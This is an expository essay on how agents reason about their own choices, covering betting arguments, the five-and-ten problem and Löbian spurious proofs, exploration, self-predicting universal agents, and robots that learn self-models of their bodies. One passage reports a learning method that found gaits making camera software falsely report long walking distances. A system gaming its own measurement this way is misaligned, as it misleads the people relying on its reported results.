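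The main arguments for the strong thesis concern betting. Decision theorists often measure how strongly someone believes something by the price at which he would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on it. Suppose he considers 90 a fair price for a bet that pays 200 if it rains. His betting rate is then 90/200, so his probability for rain is 0.45.

Suppose we offer the robot bets on its own route. Taking the bridge is worth 10 points to it and taking the tunnel is worth 6. The first bet costs 10 points and pays 15 if the robot takes the tunnel. Buying this bet and taking the tunnel would give it 6 + 5 = 11 points, which is more than the 10 it would get from the bridge, so it should do both. The second bet costs 4 points and pays 6 if the robot takes the tunnel. Buying this bet and taking the tunnel would give it only 6 + 2 = 8 points, so it should refuse. The ratio of price to prize is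 two thirds in both cases. Spohn concluded that a deliberator has no betting rate for its own options, because its willingness to bet depends on how much it would gain and not on the odds.

As Rabinowicz reconstructs it, this argument assumes the robot is certain that it will take the tunnel if it buys a profitable bet on doing so. To be certain of this, the robot must be certain that it is rational. But if it is certain of that and has worked out which action is rational, it also knows what it will do, which the weak thesis rules out.

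Levi treats the bet and the route as a single decision. Suppose we offer the robot a bet that pays 5 points if it takes the bridge. If the bridge is worth 10 points, buying the bet at price P and taking the bridge gives the robot 15 − P points. For any price below 5, this is the robot's best choice, and at exactly 5 it loses nothing. The fair price is therefore 5, the whole prize, so the robot's betting rate for the bridge is 1. If betting rates are probabilities, the robot is certain it will take the bridge. By the weak thesis, the tunnel is then no longer an option. Only rational options remain, so the instruction to choose the best option never rules anything out. Levi thought this would make principles of rational choice empty, so he concluded that the robot should not assign probabilities to its own choices.

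Rabinowicz objected that the robot has shown only that it is willing to buy the bet and take the bridge together. A driver behind a slow lorry may be willing to pull out and accelerate, but he should not be willing to accelerate if he has any doubt that he will pull out. Similarly, a robot with any doubt about its route would not pay 5 points for a bet that pays at most 5. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replied that the robot can have no such doubt, because it controls both the bet and the route and will get the combination if it chooses it. A robot that has to judge the bet separately, without control of its route, is predicting rather than deliberating.

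Levi's arithmetic is right, but the price of 5 doesn't measure what the robot believed before the offer. The robot is willing to pay that price because it can ensure that it wins the bet. Bets measure beliefs about the weather well because the bettor can't change the weather. Rabinowicz therefore accepted that deliberators have no ordinary betting rates for their options, and concluded that probabilities need not correspond to betting rates. Levi acknowledged that his argument depends on equating the two.

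Rabinowicz also described an arrangement that would measure the robot's belief without giving it a reason to favour either route. The robot agrees to a price, and the other party then decides whether the robot must buy the bet or sell it. Suppose the robot thinks it is 70% likely to take the bridge and the prize is 10 points. At a price of 6, it expects to gain a point if it buys but lose one if it sells. It expects no loss either way only at a price of 7. This works if the robot has no idea which side it will have to take and judges the deal by the worse side. Rabinowicz admitted that such uncertainty is rare, so the method is hardly practical.

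### Whether the forecast disappears

Levi said in 2007 that probabilities assigned to one's own options are useless in deliberation, and that a deliberator shouldn't use them to calculate the expected value of its options. This position is more modest than the slogan suggests, because he did not say that assigning such probabilities is incoherent.

The thesis still has large consequences, because a probability for one event often implies a probability for another. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 90% of the time, whichever choice it forecasts, and the person choosing thinks there is a 60% chance that it forecast he would take one box. His probability of taking one box is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. If he can't have a probability for his own choice, he can't have one for the forecast either. Levi concluded that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. Others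 may see this as a reason to reject the thesis.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek rejected the thesis that an agent cannot assign probabilities to its own choices while deliberating. He argued that it conflicts with standard accounts of how beliefs should change. For example, at 7:59 a delivery robot gives itself a 95% chance of taking the bridge. At 8:00 it starts to compare routes, and according to the thesis the 95% should vanish, although the robot has learned nothing that counts against it. A minute later the robot has decided, and it can assign a probability again. Hájek also found it odd that onlookers could assign a probability to a person's choice while the person choosing, who usually has better evidence, could not.

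Yang Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, replied that such gaps are common. Suppose Miss Marple is 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she finds new evidence, and she spends the afternoon working out what it means. At three o'clock it would be misleading to say she is 75% confident, but she has no new figure yet. An airport arrivals board has a similar gap while its flaps are spinning. In both cases a record of the old answer may survive, but nobody should rely on it during the update. Liu and Price allow that someone could still call this record a probability, so part of the dispute is about words.

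Liu and Price also argue that deliberation would crowd out prediction even on a faster processor. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you normally think about the weather, not about your own mind. Similarly, if someone asks what you are going to do when you are still deciding, you think about what to do. Liu and Price take this idea from the philosopher Richard Moran and give the example of a bed and breakfast owner who asks a guest whether he will have toast and also whether he expects to order toast today. Once he is answering the first question, the second repeats it. The phone in his pocket could still predict his order, but they don't count it as part of the agent because it isn't responsible for the decision.

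An engineer could build a robot that does both at once, with one process comparing the routes while another keeps and updates the figure of 95%. Liu and Price would presumably treat the second process like the phone. A person may have a natural boundary around whatever takes responsibility for a decision, but in the robot that boundary depends on how we choose to describe the machine, much as its abilities depend on where we cut its output lines.

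For a designer, the more useful question is how the forecast may be used. The depot can use it to decide which gate to open, but the planner should not raise the bridge's score because the robot usually takes the bridge. The decision theorist James Joyce defended assigning probabilities to one's own actions, but in a passage that Liu and Price quote, he held that it is always a mistake to infer from how likely one is to do something that one should do it. In an earlier paper, Liu and Price (2018) argued that one of Joyce's own principles is effectively the crowding-out thesis. Katia Vavova describes that thesis as a claim about which evidence it is rational to take into account when deliberating, so a deliberator can have evidence that it would be irrational to use.

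However, an agent's probabilities for its own options can sometimes be legitimate evidence about something else that matters to the choice. In Death in Damascus, a standard example, a man must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death is waiting in whichever city he was reliably predicted to visit. If he notices that he is inclined to go to Aleppo, he has evidence that Death is there, so Damascus looks better, but once he leans towards Damascus, Aleppo looks better for the same reason. He is like a contrary machine, which does the opposite of what is forecast, except that the forecasts are his own inclinations. Rabinowicz used the case to argue that such probabilities can help explain why some deliberations are unstable.

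Rabinowicz also suggested that a deliberator could spend less time on options that it is unlikely to choose. This would save the delivery robot some computation, but if the robot skips the tunnel because it rarely goes that way, it won't notice the morning when the tunnel takes ten minutes, and its forecast will come true because it stopped checking. A planner that does check unlikely options can still consider the tunnel when it has only a rough forecast of its choice, but a robot that could prove from its own program that it will take the bridge might draw false conclusions about what would happen if it took the tunnel.

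## Reasoning about options when the machine knows its own program

Suppose a machine can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and its only goal is to get as much money as possible. It has its own source code and an exact description of its surroundings. It should take the ten, but *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a program that reasons about this choice, proves nothing false, and takes the five. Researchers call this the five-and-ten problem.

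The problem comes from how ordinary logic treats the word "if". The statement "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. So if the machine doesn't take the ten, the statement "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true, and so is "if I take the ten, I get a million dollars". Logicians call such statements vacuously true. When the delivery robot takes the bridge, the statement "if the robot takes the tunnel, it will arrive next week" is vacuously true as well.

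Using conditional probabilities leads to a similar problem. The probability of getting ten dollars given that the machine takes the ten is the probability of both divided by the probability of taking the ten. If the machine is certain that it will take the five, this is zero divided by zero, so the machine has no estimate for taking the ten.

A machine that already knows it will take the five can't learn much from statements that begin "if I take the ten". The five-and-ten problem is worse, because proving one of these statements causes the machine to take the five.

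### A proof that makes itself true

Demski and Garrabrant's machine chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, and gets the value of the bill it takes. It spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

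Let A be the bill the machine takes and U the number of dollars it gets, and let P be the statement

(A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0).

The argument uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It says that if you can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then you can prove P. Writing □P for "P is provable", the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P.

Löb's theorem implies that a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only if it can also prove P itself. This is surprising because the claim seems safe to assume for any statement.

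For the machine, the derivation goes as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable. The search will find a proof, and since 5 is greater than 0, the machine will take the five.
2. The machine then gets five dollars, so the first half of P is true.
3. The machine does not take the ten, so the second half of P is vacuously true.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The machine can prove this by going through the first three steps, because it has its own program and the rule for its surroundings.
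5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The search finds a proof, and the machine takes the five.

A machine choosing between $5 and $10 may take the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would get it nothing. That conclusion is true only because the machine takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Checking the proof again would not help, because the proof is valid.

### What the search has to be like

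Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, but a real machine eventually has to stop searching for one. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) introduced a version of the theorem for machines with limited memory and time, so a time limit is no protection if it is long enough.

The first step also assumes that nothing else ends the search before the machine finds a proof of P. Demski and Garrabrant's program guarantees this, because it ignores proofs that favour the ten. A more natural program would act on the first ranking it proved, whichever bill it favoured. In *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a reader objected that such a program can't establish the first step. It would have to prove that it won't find a proof favouring the ten first, and this doesn't follow from the assumption that P is provable. The reader found the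 one-sided program uninteresting, since its designer had more or less ensured that it would take the five.

The objection is correct about the derivation, but a one-sided search is not far-fetched. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012) separates the machine that acts from the program that finds its proofs. (cousin_it is the online name of Vladimir Slepnev, who built several of the early models.) The machine checks every proof it receives and acts only on valid ones. If the proof finder looks only for proofs that favour the worse action, Löb's theorem guarantees that it will find one, and the machine will accept it. A machine that relies on another program for its proofs can therefore choose the worse action even though every proof it accepts is valid.

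Demski and Garrabrant accept that a machine that checks short proofs first will take the ten dollars in the original problem, since both payoffs follow in a line or two from the rule for its surroundings. They warn that this may change when the surroundings are harder to predict. cousin_it pointed out that the proof that the better action pays ten dollars becomes long if the money arrives only after a complicated calculation. The spurious proof stays short because it doesn't depend on that calculation. However, when readers asked for surroundings in which a search by length would certainly go wrong, he didn't know of any, and he noted that Löb's theorem doesn't settle the matter because the machine might find another proof first. So a search that looks only for one kind of ranking is certain to fail in this way, while other searches might.

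### Machines that don't compare

In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein traced the failure to comparing actions. Suppose a machine instead takes any action that it can prove will bring at least seven dollars. To take the five, it would need a proof of "if I take the five, I get at least seven dollars". With that proof, it would take the five and get only five dollars, which would make the statement false. So no such proof exists if the machine's proof system proves only truths. The machine can still prove absurd statements about the action it doesn't take, but it never acts on them.

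The drawback is that the machine settles for seven dollars or more, even if it could get more by looking further. Fallenstein showed that the problem returns if the machine has a fallback action and departs from it only for a provably better one. With the ten as its fallback, the machine can prove that taking the ten pays one dollar, and so take the five. The statement about the ten is then vacuously true, because the machine doesn't take the ten.

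In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe a program that aims for the best result without this comparison. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. In the five-and-ten problem, it starts with the outcome of getting ten dollars, finds no proof that taking the five leads there, proves that taking the ten does, and takes the ten. But before moving to the next outcome, it must know that no such proof exists for the current one, and no ordinary program can always determine this. It also needs proofs about consequences, while the delivery robot has only an estimate of when it will arrive.

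### Cutting the program off from the action

The five-and-ten problem doesn't arise for the delivery robot's planner, because the planner's time estimates don't refer to its own code. In effect, the planner treats the route as something that could be set from outside.

Judea Pearl's theory of interventions makes this exact. A modeller draws a graph with arrows from causes to effects, in which the machine's action is a single node. To work out what an action would cause, she deletes the arrows into that node, sets the node to the action, and traces the effects. This resembles the cut that McCarthy and Hayes made in 1969. In the five-and-ten problem, she deletes the arrow from the program to the action, sets the action to "take the ten", and finds that the machine gets ten dollars. Even if the machine knows that its program outputs "five", there is no contradiction, because the program no longer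 determines the action in the altered graph.

The method requires somebody to draw the graph. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a detailed enough description of a computer contains transistors but no node labelled "action". Leaving out the transistors can hide real consequences. Suppose one choice takes so much computation that it overheats the processor. A graph that shows the action as a single node, without the physical computation that produces it, will omit the overheating.

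### Doing whatever one has proved one won't do

Another remedy lets the machine reason about its whole program but stops it from proving what it will do. Before it ranks its options, the machine looks for a proof that it will not take the five or that it will not take the ten. If it finds one, it immediately takes the option that the proof ruled out. Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe."

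Under this rule, the machine takes any action it proves it won't take. It never has to do so if its proof system proves only truths, because taking the action would make the proved statement false. The rule also removes the spurious proof. Suppose the machine could prove that if it takes the ten, it gets nothing. From the rule for its surroundings, it can prove that if it takes the ten, it gets ten dollars. Together these statements imply that it doesn't take the ten. But then its first search would have found a proof of that, and it would have taken the ten, making the proved statement false. So a proof system that proves only truths can't prove that the ten yields nothing.

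The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2014) summarises a result by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen about simple proof-searching agents in a predictable universe. If these agents know the order in which they search for proofs, playing chicken is the only way to guarantee that they behave optimally.

The first search has to cover every proof that could lead to a bad choice, which may take far longer than the decision is worth. The rule is also alarming in a machine that acts in the world. If "drive off the bridge" is one of the delivery robot's options, the robot must do it if it finds a proof that it won't, and one false assumption about its own program could make such a proof possible.

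### Uncertainty and experiment

A machine might know its program perfectly but can't be sure that its hardware will run it correctly. This doubt may lead it to give every option some probability, which avoids division by zero, but Demski and Garrabrant reply that the resulting estimates can still be unreasonable. Suppose the delivery robot would take the tunnel only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. If it takes the tunnel, it is probably damaged, and a damaged robot loses parcels, so the robot would avoid the tunnel however short the trip was. Doubt about the surroundings doesn't help either. A machine that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can find the spurious proof for that case and act on it.

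*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a machine that can keep making this mistake even as it learns. The machine takes its expectations from a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements as if traders were betting on them in a market. One trader, who starts with most of the money, bets that the ten will pay badly if the machine takes it. Those bets are void whenever the machine takes the five, so the trader never loses money, the market keeps undervaluing the ten, and the machine keeps taking the five. The example depends on an unusually unfavorable market, so it proves only that learning can fail to correct the mistake.

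The bets are settled if the machine sometimes takes the ten. Under epsilon-exploration, the machine takes each action with some small probability, whatever it believes, so it collects real data about every option. In the example above, it learns to take the ten except when it is exploring.

Exploring sometimes makes the machine do things it has good reason to avoid. If the delivery robot makes a thousand decisions a day and explores in one out of a thousand, it will act randomly about once a day. The machine must also be unable to tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could learn that taking the ten leads to a good outcome when it is exploring, and leave its estimate for all other occasions unchanged.

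Even then, the machine learns what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action habitually. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character and won't hire anyone who would steal. The interviewer might fail to predict a theft that comes from a rare random impulse, so stealing might look profitable, but someone who steals as a matter of policy won't get the job.

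Demski and Garrabrant study the choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill because people make it easily and nobody can say exactly how. They don't expect future machines to take the five. A person who knows she will take the ten may think she would have to be blind to take the five. This prediction is odd but harmless, because the five still looks worse to her.

### When another machine runs the same program

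Soares and Fallenstein argue that Pearl's method goes wrong when something else in the world depends on the same program. Suppose two robots with identical deterministic programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each knows the other is identical. If both cooperate, each gets $2, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, it gets $3 and the other gets nothing.

Neither robot's action causes the other's, so when we cut one robot's program off from its action, the other robot's action doesn't change. Let p be the probability that the other robot cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 2p dollars on average, and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is worth a dollar more whatever p is, so both robots defect and get $1 each. The calculation gives weight to cases in which one robot cooperates while the other defects, which can't happen.

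Many decision theorists think that defecting is nevertheless rational, because each robot would do better by defecting whatever its copy does. Soares and Fallenstein answer with an argument about timing. Suppose a single robot can rewrite its program before it is copied. If it uses Pearl's method to evaluate the rewrite, it will make itself a cooperator, because both robots will inherit the change and each will get $2. If it waits until after the copying, the same method leads it to defect. The robot's goals are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from when the cut is made.

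Soares and Fallenstein would prefer to put the cut at the output of the program, so that setting the output to "cooperate" changes what both robots do. This gives the right answer for exact copies, but it's hard to say what else in the world should change. The other robot might run the same calculation in a different programming language, or do what the first robot does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Also, if a deterministic program had given an output it can't give, some facts of logic would have been different, and nobody knows which ones to change. They knew of no fully satisfactory account.

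Exploration also causes problems when a machine has copies or when its choices are forecast. In a second example from *Two Major Obstacles*, the machine gets a reward for taking the ten and a much larger one if a forecaster predicts that it will take the five. The forecaster doesn't know when the machine will explore, so the forecast is the same whichever bill an experiment selects. Taking the ten therefore earns more in every experiment, and the machine learns to take it almost always and misses the larger reward. cousin_it added that if two copies explore independently, they can't learn from their experiments how their ordinary choices are connected. A designer could make them share one source of randomness, but that would in effect tell each machine where its copy is.

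### Agents that predict themselves

In all these problems the machine has to reason about its own behaviour, and a branch of AI theory now includes this reasoning in its definition of an ideal agent. The theory starts from AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations and weights each one by 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length of its program in bits. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will also choose the best actions later. AIXI is not computable, so no environment it considers can contain an AIXI agent.

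In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that has hypotheses about its own behaviour as well as its environment. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that Self-AIXI predicts its own future actions, whereas AIXI plans over all sequences of future actions. Self-AIXI scores each action it could take now by forecasting how the environment will respond and how it will itself behave afterwards, then takes the action with the highest score. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people arguably plan in the same way, since they make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

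Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI. According to *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), their argument relies on unjustified assumptions, and a version with random exploration can do without them. If a\* is the action with the highest score and |𝒜| is the number of actions, this version takes action a with probability

π(a) = (1 − τ)[a = a\*] + τ/|𝒜|,

where the square bracket is 1 if a is a\* and 0 otherwise. With two actions and τ = 0.02, the agent takes the lower-scoring action 1% of the time. The proof shows that its performance eventually comes within a small margin of the best possible. The margin remains because the agent never stops exploring, so the repair has the costs of exploration described above.

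An agent that predicts itself also needs to include its actual behaviour among the hypotheses it considers, a condition researchers call a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet because a program that uses its own forecasts can be more complicated than anything the forecasts cover, as in Lloyd's proof about deciders. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this problem with an imaginary device that answers questions about machines, including machines that consult the same device.

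Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, defines the oracle exactly. Each question to the oracle is whether a machine T, given a history of observations, will output 1 with a probability greater than a threshold p. For each machine and history, there must be a number q such that the oracle answers yes when q is greater than p and no when q is less than p. When q equals p, the oracle may answer at random. If T always produces an answer, q is the probability that it outputs 1. If T might run forever, q can be any number from the probability that T outputs 1 up to the probability that it doesn't output 0.

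Suppose the contrary robot asks this oracle whether q, the probability that it will take the bridge, is greater than one half, and then does the opposite of what the oracle says. If q were greater than one half, the oracle would say yes and the robot would certainly take the tunnel, so q would be 0. If q were less than one half, the oracle would say no and the robot would certainly take the bridge, so q would be 1. The only consistent value is one half, with the oracle answering yes half the time. Because the oracle can answer randomly, it avoids the contradiction that made Lloyd's forecaster fail.

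Reflective oracles exist as mathematical objects, and a program can approximate some of them, though it may never know how close it has come. Kusum uses an oracle O to define a predictor ξ that belongs to the class of hypotheses it considers. For every hypothesis ν in the class and every sequence of observations σ,

ξ(σ) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(σ),

where K(ν) is the length of the shortest description of ν. So no hypothesis in the class can ever predict better than ξ by more than a fixed amount, which depends on how long the hypothesis takes to describe. Kusum also proves that any hypothesis a program can compute from ξ's own forecasts is in the class. The class can therefore include a world in which somebody reads the forecasts and acts on them. These are results about prediction, and they leave open how an agent should use the predictions to choose.

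Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) developed a theory of choice along these lines in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents have beliefs about whole universes that include the agents themselves, and they predict both their own actions and their observations. An agent's predictions converge to the truth if its hypotheses include the true universe. The researchers used reflective oracles to construct agents that meet this condition while considering every computable universe.

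Such an agent treats its own action as evidence about what similar agents will do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, it expects the copy to make the same choice it does, so it cooperates and gets $2. It does this without a cut and without being told where its copy is. Meulemans and colleagues argue that this is the rational way to choose for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

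Soares and Fallenstein had already described a case in which choosing by evidence is expensive. An investing machine thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the machine perfectly, demands $100 million. He sends the demand only if there is no scandal and the machine will pay, or there is a scandal and the machine won't pay. The machine knows all this. Once it has received the demand, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so a machine that chooses by evidence pays the $100 million because it expects to lose $150 million if it refuses. But paying doesn't prevent scandals. A machine that would pay loses about $100.2 million on average, while one that would refuse loses only the $0.6 million average cost of scandals.

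Meulemans and colleagues also proved that their agents, given a grain of truth, converge up to a small error to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's behaviour is the best response to its own beliefs. Those beliefs must match what the agent observes, but it observes only the results of actions that some agent takes. A machine that took the five every day because it expected nothing from the ten could therefore be in equilibrium.

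## Robots that learn what their bodies can do

A robot that never tries a movement may never find out that it was wrong about the result. Engineers usually deal with this by giving the robot a description of its body before it starts work, including the length of each limb and the range of each joint. That description stops being accurate when a leg breaks or somebody fits a longer gripper, so some roboticists have built robots that work out the description themselves by moving and recording what happens.

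These robots learn a bodily self-model, which takes a posture and a series of motor commands and predicts where the robot or its limbs will end up. Conditional choice needs that information. Suppose the delivery robot can reach for a parcel over or under a pipe. It runs both series of commands through its self-model, finds that its elbow would hit the pipe on the upper path, and reaches underneath. In McCarthy and Hayes's terms, the robot is trying out different signals on its free output lines, but in a simulation. The simulation can be wrong if the self-model doesn't match the body. For example, a robot with a bent arm and a self-model of a straight one will plan movements that it can't make.

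### Movements that tell two bodies apart

In an early attempt, Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, in *Automated Synthesis of Body Schema using Multiple Sensor Modalities*, gave a program the size of a four-legged robot's main body, but not the lengths of its eight leg parts or how they fitted together. The robot moved into a random pose with its knees locked, then held still while the researchers measured its tilt, its height and which feet were touching the ground. The program then bred simulated bodies and kept the ones that would have given the same readings in the same pose. After nine poses, only one run in ten had found the whole body plan. The researchers kept the joints within 30 degrees of their starting position because a robot with no self-model might damage itself by moving.

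A random movement may also teach the robot very little. Suppose one candidate model has a leg part attached to the robot's body, and another has it attached to the end of the front leg. If both models predict that the robot will tilt by ten degrees when it lifts its right leg, lifting that leg won't help decide between them. If they predict ten degrees and forty degrees for another movement, the robot should make that movement.

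In 2006 the three researchers published a procedure based on this idea. The new robot had eight motorized joints and two tilt sensors, and its program started without knowing whether the limbs formed a chain, a star or some other flat arrangement. The procedure had four steps:

1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
2. The program searches for 15 candidate self-models, each a simulated body that would have tilted in roughly the same way.
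3. It searches for the movement on which the candidates disagree most.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the program revises the candidates to fit everything recorded so far.

The program repeated the last two steps until the robot had made 16 movements and then used the most accurate candidate to design a way of walking. The researchers compared this with two procedures that used random movements. They ran each procedure 30 times, with 16 movements per run and about 250,000 internal simulations.

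| How the robot chose its movements | Runs with the correct body plan | Average model error | Average error in a damaged leg's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, with all the modelling afterwards | 7 of 30 | 9.6 cm | 5.6 cm |
| At random, with modelling after each movement | 8 of 30 | 9.7 cm | 4.6 cm |
| To make the candidates disagree | 13 of 30 | 7.3 cm | 2.2 cm |

With only 30 runs each, the gap between 13 and 8 could easily be luck. The results for the damaged leg are more convincing because the errors were less than half as large and varied much less from run to run.

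Even the best procedure got the body plan wrong more often than right. A robot that doesn't know its own shape can still check whether its candidate models agree with each other. Across the 30 runs, those with more disagreement among candidates also tended to have larger errors. The rank correlation was a modest 0.425, so agreement is a useful but not reliable sign of accuracy. The researchers used it to pick the best of the 30 runs and based the walking experiments on that run's model. Those experiments show what a robot can do with a good self-model, and a robot that went through the procedure only once would probably have had a worse one.

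The program designed 30 gaits by simulating candidates on the chosen model and looking for the ones that would carry the robot furthest. When the physical robot tried them, it didn't travel exactly as far as predicted, but it clearly moved forward, which it did not do with 30 random gaits. The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. When a robot's readings no longer match its model's predictions, the procedure restarts the cycle from the old model. The program now assumed that the limbs were still connected as before and changed only their lengths in the model. It found the shortened leg and designed a new gait to compensate.

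This robot chose movements by comparing how much it would learn from them, and gaits by comparing how far they would take it. The first comparison also let the robot safely be wrong about its abilities for a while, because a movement with a result it had not predicted improved its model.

### Walking without finding out what broke

A robot with a broken leg may be able to walk again without knowing which leg broke. Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, gave a six-legged robot a simulation of its undamaged body and never updated it. Their program searched the simulation for fast gaits and occasionally tested one on the real robot. For each gait c that it tested, it recorded the mismatch

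T(c) = |distance predicted by the self-model − distance measured on the robot|.

From these tests, the program learned to estimate the mismatch for gaits the robot hadn't tried. It then looked for gaits with a long predicted distance and a small estimated mismatch. If a leg is missing, gaits that rely on it go much worse than predicted, so the program avoids them. Gaits that would hold that leg in the air go about as well as predicted.

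The undamaged robot covered 78 cm in three seconds with a standard insect-like gait. After each of five kinds of damage, the same gait moved it at most 26 cm, and it fell over when it was missing its right hind leg. T-Resilience found a faster gait in every case, using 25 three-second tests and about 20 minutes in all. Where the old gait still moved the robot forward, the new one typically took it between 1.8 and 4.5 times as far.

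Koos and colleagues also wrote their own version of the 2006 procedure and ran it on the same robot. They reported that it found no working gait for any of the damage they tested. Sometimes it had the wrong body plan, and in other cases it designed gaits that worked in simulation but made the real robot fall over or walk backwards, a problem roboticists call the reality gap. A full run took about 250 minutes, so the procedure was at a disadvantage when they compared the methods after 20 minutes, but it also did worse when each method had the same number of tests.

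The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers ran each method only five times per kind of damage, they programmed the competing method themselves, and their robot had 18 motors where the original had eight. But their criticism of the 2006 procedure does not depend on the comparison. Much of the work in that procedure may go into parts of the self-model that don't matter for walking, and the procedure cannot predict that a gait will fail outside the simulation.

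Both robots rely on a self-model, but one repairs it while the other learns where it is no longer accurate. The second approach also turned out to help when sensors are unreliable. The six-legged robot used camera images to estimate how far it had walked, and a simpler learning method without a self-model found gaits that made the camera software falsely report long distances. T-Resilience rejected such gaits because the reported distance didn't match the self-model's prediction.

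T-Resilience did less well when a hind leg was missing. About half the test gaits tipped the robot over, and the program learned nothing from those tests. Its result was not statistically better than the simpler method's. Koos and colleagues suggested that a robot this badly damaged should first repair its self-model with the 2006 procedure, then use T-Resilience with the repaired model. In 2015, Cully, Mouret and others developed the search differently by having the robot compute a large collection of different gaits in simulation before any damage occurred. After it was damaged, the robot tried promising gaits until one worked well enough, again without diagnosing the damage.

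### One self-model for many tasks

A collection of gaits is enough for a robot that only has to walk, but it doesn't help a robot pick up a parcel or squeeze past a shelf. In 2019, Robert Kwiatkowski and Hod Lipson at Columbia University built a self-model without deciding in advance what the robot would use it for. Evarts (2019) describes the experiment for the university in *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines*. A robot arm with four joints moved at random and recorded about a thousand paths of a hundred points each. After less than 35 hours of training on these data, a neural network could predict the arm's position to within about four centimetres.

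The arm then used the self-model to pick up objects and drop them into a container. It succeeded every time when it could correct its position after each step, and 44% of the time when it had to follow a plan from start to finish without feedback. An error of four centimetres matters far less if the robot can see and correct it. The test with feedback resembles McCarthy and Hayes's can_b, and the test without feedback resembles their can_a. The researchers also replaced one part of the arm with a deformed one. The robot detected the change, retrained its self-model and resumed the task with little loss of performance.

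*Zero Shot Learning on Simulated Robots* (Kwiatkowski and Lipson, 2019) tested how much direct practice a self-model saves, using several simulated bodies, from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid. Each body moved at random, and a self-model learned to predict the body's next state from its present state and action. A standard learning program then practised walking entirely inside the self-model. For the humanoid, a self-model built from 3,000 recorded movements worked as well as a million steps of direct practice. The program could also learn to jump without new recordings, although the researchers still had to define a good jump for it.

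The self-model saved more data for more complicated bodies, and the relation was close to linear. The saving shrank as data became plentiful. With 1,000 recorded movements, direct practice needed about 526 times as much data to match the humanoid's self-model, but with 100,000 it needed only ten times as much. With plentiful data, a better method of direct learning made the self-model unnecessary for some of the simpler bodies. So a self-model is most useful for a complicated robot that has many things to learn but can't make many trials. The evidence comes from a handful of simulated robots, which can't be damaged by falls.

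### Asking whether the elbow will hit the shelf

A model that predicts only the position of a robot's hand will miss a collision at the elbow. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) trained a network to take the robot's joint angles and any point in space, and predict the distance from that point to the robot's surface. This distance is zero at the surface, so a planner can check a posture for collisions by computing it for points all over an obstacle.

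Five depth cameras recorded a real arm in 7,888 random postures, at about eight seconds each. The self-model was accurate to about one per cent of the arm's working space. In a simulated version of the task, the researchers gave a planner 100 targets to reach around a block. Using the self-model, the planner found 95 paths that were predicted to be free of collisions, and 92 of them were. Three errors are a small share, but a robot working near people might need a wider safety margin than the self-model provided.

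The same self-model could identify some kinds of damage. The researchers unplugged a motor in one test, which left a joint stuck at 90 degrees, and attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm in another. In both cases the arm no longer looked as predicted, so the program searched for the joint angles that would best explain what the cameras saw. With the motor unplugged, the inferred angle for that joint was always about 90 degrees, whatever command the robot had sent. With the stick attached, the inferred angles matched the commands, so the motors were working and the body must have changed shape. The robot could make this diagnosis from a single observation.

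This distinction is useful to a planner because the unplugged motor removes abilities, since commands to that joint no longer work, while the stick adds some by letting the arm touch things that were out of reach. Chen and colleagues updated the self-model with 50 new observations and about eight minutes of training. They left open what to do if a motor fails and the shape changes at the same time, which seems likely in a real accident.

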